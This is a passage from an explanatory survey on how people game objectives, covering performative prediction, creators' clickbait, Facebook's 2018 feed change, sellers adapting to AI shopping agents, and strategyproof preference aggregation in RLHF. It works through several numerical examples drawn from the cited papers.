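To adapt one of their examples, suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups. If everyone paid the same interest, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. (Realistic rates would be much lower.) The bank charges more interest to people it considers risky and less to the others, and higher interest makes people more likely to default. If the bank predicts default rates of (50 + θ)% and (50 − θ)%, the actual rates become (70 + 0.2θ)% and (30 − 0.2θ)%.

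The bank starts by predicting 70% and 30%, and the actual rates become 74% and 26%. It retrains and predicts those figures, and the rates become 74.8% and 25.2%. Each round reduces the remaining gap to a fifth of its size, and the process settles at 75% and 25%, where predictions and outcomes agree.

But other predictions have a smaller average squared error. If the bank predicted 83.3% and 16.7%, the actual rates would be 76.7% and 23.3%. Every forecast would be wrong by almost 7 percentage points, yet the average squared error for individual borrowers would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The exaggerated forecasts make borrowers' outcomes more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

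Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways of reducing error *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are, and *steering*, which means changing the data. The optimal rule is best only by the bank's own measure, and partly because it makes more people in the risky group default. A designer who cares about borrowers should therefore not use predictive error as the objective.

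Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if people respond weakly enough. The condition is that εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error, and γ how sharply the error rises as the rule departs from its best setting. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. They also bound the distance between stable and optimal rules under similar conditions.

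That distance can be too large to help. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges on the worst rule of all. With suitable numbers, the rule is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data respond by moving to z = 0.75θ, and the designer wants to minimise a loss of

θ²/2 − θz.

At θ = 1, z is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. On those data, θ = 0.75 would have a lower loss, −0.28. But switching to it lowers z to 0.56, and the actual loss is −0.14. Each update reduces the loss on the data available at the time, but repeated retraining brings θ to 0, where the loss is 0, the highest that any rule produces.

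A designer who only retrains would not discover the mistake, because the data at a stable rule show how alternatives would perform if behaviour stayed the same. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic recommend estimating how the data change under different rules and using that estimate to choose a rule. This requires trying several rules or making assumptions about people's behaviour. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes responses change smoothly, whereas models such as strategic classification derive them from people's goals. The classroom example violates the smoothness assumption because all the students switch from studying to cheating once the exam's weight falls below twice that of homework.

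### Creators who compete for recommendations

Recommendation systems on content platforms commonly favour whatever gets the most engagement, such as clicks, comments or viewing time. Creators can increase engagement by making better content or by using tricks such as misleading headlines. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models what creators choose.

Each creator picks a level of quality q and a level of tricks g. In one version, all users have the same tastes, engagement is q + g, and each user gets a benefit of q − g + 1. Users ignore any item that would give them a negative benefit, and the platform recommends whichever remaining item has the most engagement. A creator gains 1 from being recommended and loses q by producing quality q.

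Suppose there are two creators and tricks are free. Each creator adds tricks until the user's benefit is zero, at g = q + 1. To get more engagement than the other, a creator then has to raise quality, which lets it add more tricks before the user's benefit reaches zero. If both chose the same quality, either could win every user by raising its quality slightly, so in equilibrium each picks its quality at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The table compares the averages for recommended content under three ranking rules.

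| Platform recommends | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaging item | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Highest-quality item | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement gives users good content, but the tricks in it cancel out all of its value to them. They would be better off with random recommendations of content made without effort, as long as they get some benefit from such content. If they get none, neither method benefits them. Immorlica and colleagues also find cases with two types of user in which ranking by engagement is better for users than random recommendations.

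Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking content by quality can produce more engagement than ranking it by engagement, even though ranking by engagement would be better if the content never changed. This can happen when users differ widely in how many tricks they tolerate. Under engagement ranking, each creator then targets one type of user and can win only a small share of users, so creators have little reason to invest in quality.

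The model predicts that items with more tricks tend to have higher quality, because users would otherwise reject them. Immorlica and colleagues checked this in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, treating an angry tone as a trick and the number of favourites as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had more favourites, but the correlation was only 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Favourites are also a doubtful measure of quality, because people may favourite a tweet for its anger.

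### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking of posts to 
pursue a new objective, "meaningful social interactions", which favoured posts that started conversations. NewsWhip's *What does the Facebook News Feed change really mean for content?* (2018) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that users would see more from friends, family and groups, and less from businesses, brands and media. He said the aim was to strengthen people's bonds and improve their well-being.

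Much of what outsiders know about the response to Facebook's News Feed change comes from internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* summarises a 2019 internal report in which parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India said the change had forced them to be more negative. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

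Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook in 2018 that its new ranking rewarded divisive content. He told the Journal that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

These documents are good evidence that Facebook's researchers believed publishers and parties were adapting, and that some publishers and parties said they were. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed what people posted. BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook's traffic, and a party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning. Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

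Outside studies do not settle the matter. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated many news pages, but noted that such content might have risen anyway. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that researchers found a shift in engagement with US party pages in late 2018, but said they could not determine its cause without access to the algorithm. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* uses the update to estimate how design choices that strengthen echo chambers amplify misinformation and polarisation. The estimate relies on a model of why readers share articles and does not measure what publishers chose to write.

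There is also conflicting evidence on whether negative posts get more engagement. Researchers who studied nearly 3 million tweets and Facebook posts said in The Washington Post that the political posts that spread most tended to be about the opposing party. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined about 6.1 million posts by 97 media organisations in six countries and found that negative posts were rarer and got less engagement. Its data begin in 2020, so they don't cover 2018, and they come from news organisations, not parties.

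Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Facebook initially gave an angry reaction five points in its ranking but had reduced this to zero by October 2020. Confederation, a Polish party, said it had not noticed much effect. One party's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the possibility that angry posts also attract comments and shares, which the ranking could still reward.

### Sellers who adapt to AI shopping agents

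When an AI agent chooses products for a shopper, its habits act as a ranking rule for sellers. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what such agents respond to. In each scenario, the agent saw eight products in two rows of four and picked one for a typical buyer. The researchers ran 500 scenarios in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and promotional tags.

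They then estimated a score U for each product, which each feature raises or lowers. The chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to e^U. For instance, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the shop's "Overall Pick" recommendation tag adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. The table shows how several changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

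| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also affected the models' choices. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be picked about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced this bias, which remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

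These tendencies would let sellers raise prices. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without making it less likely to be chosen. Small price cuts may have no effect. When otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time.

To test how much sellers could gain by rewording, the researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description. They gave it the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and told it not to invent features. They then compared the product's market share in 200 trials with the old description and 200 with the new one. On average, the share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically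 significant effect, but some had large ones. One phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Only one seller adapted in each test, so these gains are not equilibrium results. Market shares add up to 100%, so if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, their average gain would be zero. Shoppers could still lose if the descriptions became more persuasive to agents without becoming more informative. The experiment also left out product pages and did not compare the agents with human shoppers.

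Sellers also cannot count on an AI agent's current preferences lasting. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and market shares changed substantially. In research cited by *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), language-model agents that negotiated purchases for consumers sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals.

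### What the remedies cost

Changing the weights is often the simplest remedy. In the classroom example, suppose the exam and homework marks have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Equal weights give a grade with an error variance of 0.50. Weighting the exam twice as heavily removes the reason to cheat and raises the error variance only to 0.56. But the teacher has to adjust the weights as new ways of cheating appear. If a better tool lets students gain 5 homework points an hour, the exam has to count four times as much as homework, and the error variance rises to 0.68.

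A platform's task is harder because it cannot observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest collecting occasional feedback from users and ranking by an imperfect measure of quality, although raters might misreport to influence the ranking.

Keeping the rule secret makes gaming harder, and Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. But they point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. It also weakens good incentives, since students who don't know that the exam counts double have less reason to study for it. Secrecy may do little to protect an AI shopping agent, because a seller can often run the same model and test different descriptions on it.

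Randomness can remove the reward for gaming, but it may also remove the reward for effort, as random recommendations do in the table of ranking rules. Random inspections can target gaming alone. Suppose the teacher questions a fraction a of the students about their homework and cancels any marks they got by cheating. With equal weights, an hour of cheating then adds an average of 1.5 × (1 − a) to the grade, compared with 1 for studying, so checking a third of the students is enough. This takes the teacher's time and works only if the questions reliably expose cheating. A shopping agent could also use randomness, by shuffling the products before choosing. Sellers would then no longer profit from buying a better position, but the agent would still make mistakes because of position, and it would lose any useful information in the shop's ranking.

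The designer can also rely on features that are harder to fake. In the school example, if each book cost 0.08 instead of 0.04, a cutoff of 125 books would be enough to admit the right children. Fewer deserving families would have to buy books, although the unluckiest would still spend almost 2.

Making tricks harder can lower quality when people compete. In the recommendation example, suppose a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, instead of none. Creators now spend part of their effort on tricks, and the average quality of recommended content falls from 0.67 to 0.14. Users' average benefit still rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because there are also fewer tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls in this way whenever all users have the same tastes and effortless content is not too unpleasant. They infer that a platform might raise quality by publishing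 its ranking formula, since creators would no longer need to spend effort working out how to game it.

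## Can an objective be built from people's stated preferences if they may misreport them?

A designer can ask people what a system should aim for and build the objective from their answers. People can then game the objective just by misreporting what they want, without changing their behavior as they would have to with a score. The designer therefore needs a rule for combining the answers that still works when people choose their answers with the rule in mind.

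### When the system takes the average

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share an AI assistant and must decide how cautious it should be on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana wants 0.2, Ben 0.4 and Cleo 0.9. Each reports a number, the assistant uses the mean, and each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

Honest reports give a setting of 0.5, but Ben can get exactly 0.4 by reporting 0.1. Ana and Cleo have similar reasons to exaggerate. In the only equilibrium, Ana reports 0, Ben 0.2 and Cleo 1, so the setting is 0.4. Ana would like it lower and Cleo would like it higher, but neither can report anything more extreme.

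The designer wanted the true mean but cannot recover it from the reports, because all three people would have reported the same numbers as they did if Ana had wanted 0.3 and Cleo 0.5.

The exaggeration happens to do little harm here. The three people's distances from their ideals total 0.7 at a setting of 0.4, compared with 0.8 at the true mean. But if their ideals were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, they would report 0.1, 1 and 1, and the assistant would use 0.7. That is the lowest of the three ideals, whose mean and median are both 0.8.

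### Why the median is safe

If the assistant uses the median, honest reports give a setting of 0.4. Cleo can change this only by reporting less than 0.4, which moves the setting further from what she wants. Ana can change it only by reporting more than 0.4, which is worse for her. Ben already has his ideal. The median is *strategyproof*, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed rules of this kind in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980).

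*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general test for strategyproofness that dates back to 1990 work on voting. Given everyone else's reports, each person has a menu of outcomes they could bring about with their own. A rule is strategyproof if a person's report cannot change what is on their menu and an honest report always gets them their favourite item on it. When Ana and Ben are honest, Cleo's menu under the median runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and her honest report gets her 0.4. Under the mean, her menu runs from 0.2 to 0.53, but her honest report gets her only 0.5.

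The median is safe from misreporting only if preferences are *single-peaked*, which means that each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. The median also does not depend on how far away the other ideals are. A designer who wants to minimise the sum of squared distances from people's ideals would prefer the mean, for which the sum is 0.26, to the median, for which it is 0.29.

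Medians can also contradict one another when people report several related numbers. Conitzer proposed asking people how they would trade off different types of patient. Suppose three people give the following answers, and each person's answers are consistent with one another.

| | One A is worth | One B is worth | So one A is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 B | 3 C | 3 C |
| Person 2 | 2 B | 1 C | 2 C |
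| Person 3 | 3 B | 2 C | 6 C |
| Median | 2 B | 2 C | 3 C |

The first two medians imply that one A should be worth 4 C, but the third median is 3 C. The designer could ignore one of the three columns, but the resulting objective would depend on which one they ignored.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

The median works because people's possible preferences are restricted. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies when people may rank the options in any order. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) showed that, in this case, a rule that involves no chance and can select at least three options is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always selects the same person's favourite.

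With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. With three or more, a designer who wants honest reports and no dictator has to restrict the allowed preferences, charge people for their influence, or use chance.

The simplest way to use chance is a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and follows that person's report. No one gains by lying, because a report matters only if its author is drawn. In the example, the assistant's setting would be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average setting would be 0.5, the true mean that the designer wanted. But the total distance from the three ideals would average 0.93, compared with 0.7 under the median, because the draw often selects an extreme report.

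### Charging people for their influence

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments charge each person for the loss their report causes others. Suppose the three must now choose between short and detailed answers, which are worth these amounts to them in dollars a month.

| | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 30 |
| Cleo | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 40 |

The rule selects the option with the highest reported total, which is short answers. Each person then pays

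(the best total the others could get without this person) − (the total the others get from the chosen option).

Without Ana, Ben and Cleo would get detailed answers, which are worth 40 to them together. With Ana they get nothing, so she pays 40 and is still 10 better off. Ben and Cleo pay nothing, because neither changed the result. If Ben claimed that detailed answers were worth 45 to him, detailed answers would win by 55 to 50, and he would pay 50 − 10 = 40 for something worth 30 to him. The second-price auction described earlier applies the same rule to a single item.

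VCG payments protect against a single liar but not against a group lying together. If Ben and Cleo both claim a value of 60, detailed answers win by 120 to 50. Either claim would have been enough to outvote Ana without the other, so neither Ben nor Cleo pays.

Payments also fit human feedback poorly. Developers usually pay people to rate a model's answers, and few raters would pay for influence over the result. Stating preferences in dollars would give more weight to people with more money. To calculate each rater's charge, the developer would have to work out what model it would have trained without that rater. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say financial incentives are often impractical and look for a method without them.

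Money can also go to the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the answers directly. Such payments may make a paid rater more careful, but a few cents per answer would do little to sway someone with a large stake in how the model behaves.

### How preference learning counts votes

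Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a language model's objective from people's judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual steps. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer combines their judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

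The standard reward model gives answer a a score u(a), and assumes that a rater will prefer a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The developer chooses the scores that best fit the comparisons, usually without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given enough data, and if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This is equivalent to an old voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

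Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward misreporting. Suppose three raters rank answer A first, B second and C last, while two others rank B first, A second and C last. The two who favour B can falsely report A as the worst answer by choosing C whenever they compare A and C.

| Borda count | Everyone is honest | B's supporters misreport | Both groups misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
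| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The lie puts B ahead. If A's supporters lie about B in the same way, A wins again, but C now scores higher than B, although all five raters think C is the worst. During training, the reward model scores every answer the language model tries, so this ranking would push the language model from B towards C.

Even honest comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units. Showing it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but four out of five users prefer answers without it,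 so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Researchers have proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The new model, when it scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did this 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The method addresses honest disagreement but not misreporting. If low scores count for more, a small group may be able to block an answer by pretending to hate it.

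### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues examine methods that keep each rater's preferences separate before combining them. In their model, a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. In one of their examples, rater 1 cares only about thoroughness and rater 2 only about friendliness (the feature names are added here).

| | Thoroughness | Friendliness |
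|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer b | 0.75 | 0 |

If both raters are honest, a system that maximises total reward chooses answer a, which has a total of 1, over b, which has 0.75. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like thoroughness. Answer a then appears to be worth 0 to rater 1, so the reported total for a falls to 0.5 and the system chooses b. Rater 1's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

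The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that chooses the outcome that is best for whoever is worst off. If rater 2 puts a weight of 1/2 on each of the two features, honest reports again lead to a. Rater 1 can then report preferences that would make a worthless to them, and the system switches to b.

A single rater who lies can make the system choose an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater does this by reporting the strongest preference the system allows for a feature that nobody values, while the other raters each have only mild preferences. A tighter limit on how strongly anyone can express a preference would reduce the damage.

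Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total value to the raters, however much data it has. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice brings a total of 9.9. But under an extension of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule can only follow one rater, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Following one rater brings a total of 1. Fixing two answers in advance helps only if the shared second choice is one of them, which is unlikely when there are many possible answers.

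To do better, they assume that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour without affecting the others. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, with a range of plausible values around each estimate. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst plausible case. Under this assumption, the best behaviour moves each feature as far as possible in the direction the median rater prefers, so exaggerating a preference achieves nothing. The assumption fails in the example above, where a more thorough answer has to be less friendly.

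The method is only approximately strategyproof because it estimates preferences from a limited number of comparisons, and an error can make a rater who likes a feature appear to dislike it. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

When raters are honest, the bound on how far the method falls short of the best possible average has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

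√(d/k) and k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features. The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean and shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of raters, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant.

The first part of this bound is too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. Suppose a third of raters put a weight of 5 on humour and the rest put −1 on it, and that humour can range from −1 to 1. The mean weight is 1, so the average benefit to raters is highest when humour is at its maximum. But the median weight is −1, so the method chooses the minimum, however many raters the developer recruits. The proof in the March 2025 version relies on the median approaching the mean as raters are added, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically but not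 in this example. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method on data.

### When the participants are paying customers

Payments make more sense if those who report preferences are also buying the model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers hospitals in a city, or departments of a company, that share the cost of adapting one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider then trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

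Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best choice. A group that mildly likes its least favourite answer can report that the answer is worthless, which makes the trained model produce it less often and others more often. Sun and colleagues prove that this always benefits the group, whatever the other groups report. They then adapt VCG payments to include the penalty and prove that this makes honest reporting optimal. If the provider misreads each reward by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

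Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to train one extra model for each group to see how well the others would have done without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra training runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may require the provider to pay some of the groups.

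The researchers simulated the payments with Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. When a group inflated its size or exaggerated its preference, the resulting model suited it better, but its payment rose by more than it gained. The researchers chose the lies themselves and compared a limited set of models made by blending two trained ones. The test therefore shows that the payments work as designed, but not how real customers would report.

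### When the model answers in proportion to the votes

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof under idealised conditions, which seems at first to contradict the finding about the Borda count. Preferences must be weighted sums of features, the training questions must resemble those the model will face, and raters must always choose the answer they prefer. The trained model then has the same average effect on each person as a system that picks a rater at random for every question and follows that rater's choice. If each rater is equally likely to judge any question, this amounts to a random dictatorship.

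The two analyses differ in what happens after the reward model is trained. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that looks for the single answer with the highest score, so a small change in the scores can change which answer it picks. In the other analysis, the model gives each answer about as often as raters chose it, so a rater who pretends to prefer C to A would just get C more often. A developer who trains a model hard towards the highest-scoring answers is closer to the first case, where raters can gain by lying.

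The condition that raters always choose what they prefer also matters. Suppose a rater slightly prefers one answer but, being unsure, picks it only 70% of the time. Picking it every time would make the model give that answer more often, so raters can gain by overstating their certainty.

A random dictatorship also gives too little weight to strong preferences held by few people. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would mention the grant one time in five, so the average benefit would be 0.64 instead of 3.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much of the possible benefit this method can lose.

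They found smaller losses in data on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was better but differed in how strongly they felt. But among the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, a random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and a model that maximised total welfare would each have left some worse off than a model that answered at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving more weight to whoever would fall below it. If people knew about this guarantee, however, they would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

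### Should preferences be the target at all?

All these methods assume that the system should serve some combination of people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose how to combine them deliberately. It proposes that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, should help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how developers combine and use it. The finding about the Borda count supports this argument, since a developer who pools everyone's comparisons has chosen a voting rule without intending to.

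In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject combined preferences as a target. They argue that people's stated preferences may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable. They also argue that maximising a combination of preferences is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport. They propose that each AI system instead follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected by the system has negotiated and agreed on.

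For the college chatbot, if people agree that an adviser should tell students about any aid they may qualify for, it no longer matters that most users would rather skip the information. A rater can then judge whether an answer meets that standard, and others can check this more easily than whether the rater likes the answer.

But people can also misrepresent their interests in a negotiation, for example by exaggerating how much a proposed standard would cost them. If the parties vote on three or more possible standards, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues already ask how to combine diverse preferences into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a model. So the two sides disagree more about what to ask people than about whether someone has to combine the answers.

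*Hidden Consensus* (2026) also objects that when several answers to a prompt are acceptable, many methods designed for diverse preferences train the model towards only one and discard the others. In the first example, giving Ana, Ben and Cleo an assistant each would remove the conflict and the reason to lie. This is not an option for decisions that affect everyone, such as who receives a kidney.

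### Do raters misreport?

People who have an incentive to misreport may not act on it, and none of these studies shows whether they do. Siththaranjan et al. and Kleine Buening et al. derived the incentive from theory, Sun et al. simulated the groups, and Wojtowicz et al. treated recorded choices as sincere.

An ordinary paid rater has little reason to lie, because one rater has almost no influence and may not know how the developer combines the answers. If the developer sets the assistant's caution to the mean of 1,000 answers, a rater who wants 0.9 and reports 1 raises it by only 0.0001. An organised group is a greater concern, since 100 raters who want 0.6 and all report 1 would raise the mean by 0.04. If the developer used the median instead, their exaggeration would change nothing as long as the median of honest answers was below 0.6.

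Such groups can submit feedback more easily when a developer learns from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on incentives typically assumes professional raters under contract, and proposes a way to filter and weight feedback from unvetted users. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, and asking questions that draw out more information than a choice between two answers.

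A developer could measure strategic reporting by telling a random half of its raters how it combines their answers and that the result will influence a system they use. It would tell the other half nothing. If the informed raters gave more extreme answers, strategy would be the likely reason.

There is more direct evidence that raters give unreliable answers even when they are not being strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or form one on the spot from how the question is asked. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions and so did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point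 scale.

They conclude that developers should check whether the answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. But consistency is a poor test of honesty. A rater who methodically promotes one view gives very consistent answers, so a filter that removes inconsistent raters would keep that rater and increase their share of the vote.

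## How can a designer choose when the responses are hard to predict?

Responses are hard to predict when one objective allows several equilibria, or when the other agents are learning programs or language models, which do not always behave as equilibrium theory predicts.

### Several equilibria

The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare, which either can do alone. Hunter 1's payoff comes first.

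| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 catches a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1 catches a hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both catch hares. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q expects a payoff of 4q from hunting stag, so hunting stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4.

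Suppose a designer wants both hunters to hunt stag and can add a bonus for doing so. If the designer expects the good equilibrium, no bonus is needed. To rule out the bad equilibrium, the bonus must be more than 3, so that hunting stag is worthwhile even for a hunter who ends up alone. A smaller bonus makes the good equilibrium more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a bonus of 1 lowers the probability a hunter must assign to the other hunting stag from 3/4 to 1/2.

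These two designers are solving different problems. Let E(t) be the set of equilibria that the objective t allows. The optimistic version of the designer's problem is

choose t to maximise the highest W(t, x) among all x in E(t),

and the worst-case version is

choose t to maximise the lowest W(t, x) among all x in E(t).

The price of anarchy is a worst-case measure, but research on commitment often makes optimistic assumptions about how followers respond. Its usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the leader's payoff from the best commitment. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) and *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) both assume that a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader prefers.

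With a single follower, this assumption is often harmless. In the earlier example of a supplier and a buyer, suppose the supplier commits to delivering carefully with probability p. The buyer then gets 1 + 3p from a large order and 2 + p from a small one. At p = 1/2 the buyer is indifferent, but the supplier gets 3.5 from a large order and only 1.5 from a small one. If the supplier instead commits to delivering carefully 51% of the time, the large order is strictly better for the buyer, and the supplier still earns 3.49.

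No such small adjustment works in the stag hunt, because a hunter who expects the other to catch a hare loses 3 by hunting stag. But the designer needs to pay only one hunter. If a bonus slightly above 3 ensures that hunter 1 hunts stag, hunter 2 gets 4 by joining in and needs no bonus. The designer can spend even less by promising hunter 1 the bonus only if hunter 2 fails to turn up. If both hunters believe the promise, hunter 2 turns up and the designer pays nothing.

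### What a computer can work out

Even a designer who knows everyone's payoffs may be unable to calculate the equilibria. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every large game, even with two players, and have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that such a method exists. Finding the best or worst equilibrium for the designer is NP-hard, and the designer would have to do this for every candidate objective.

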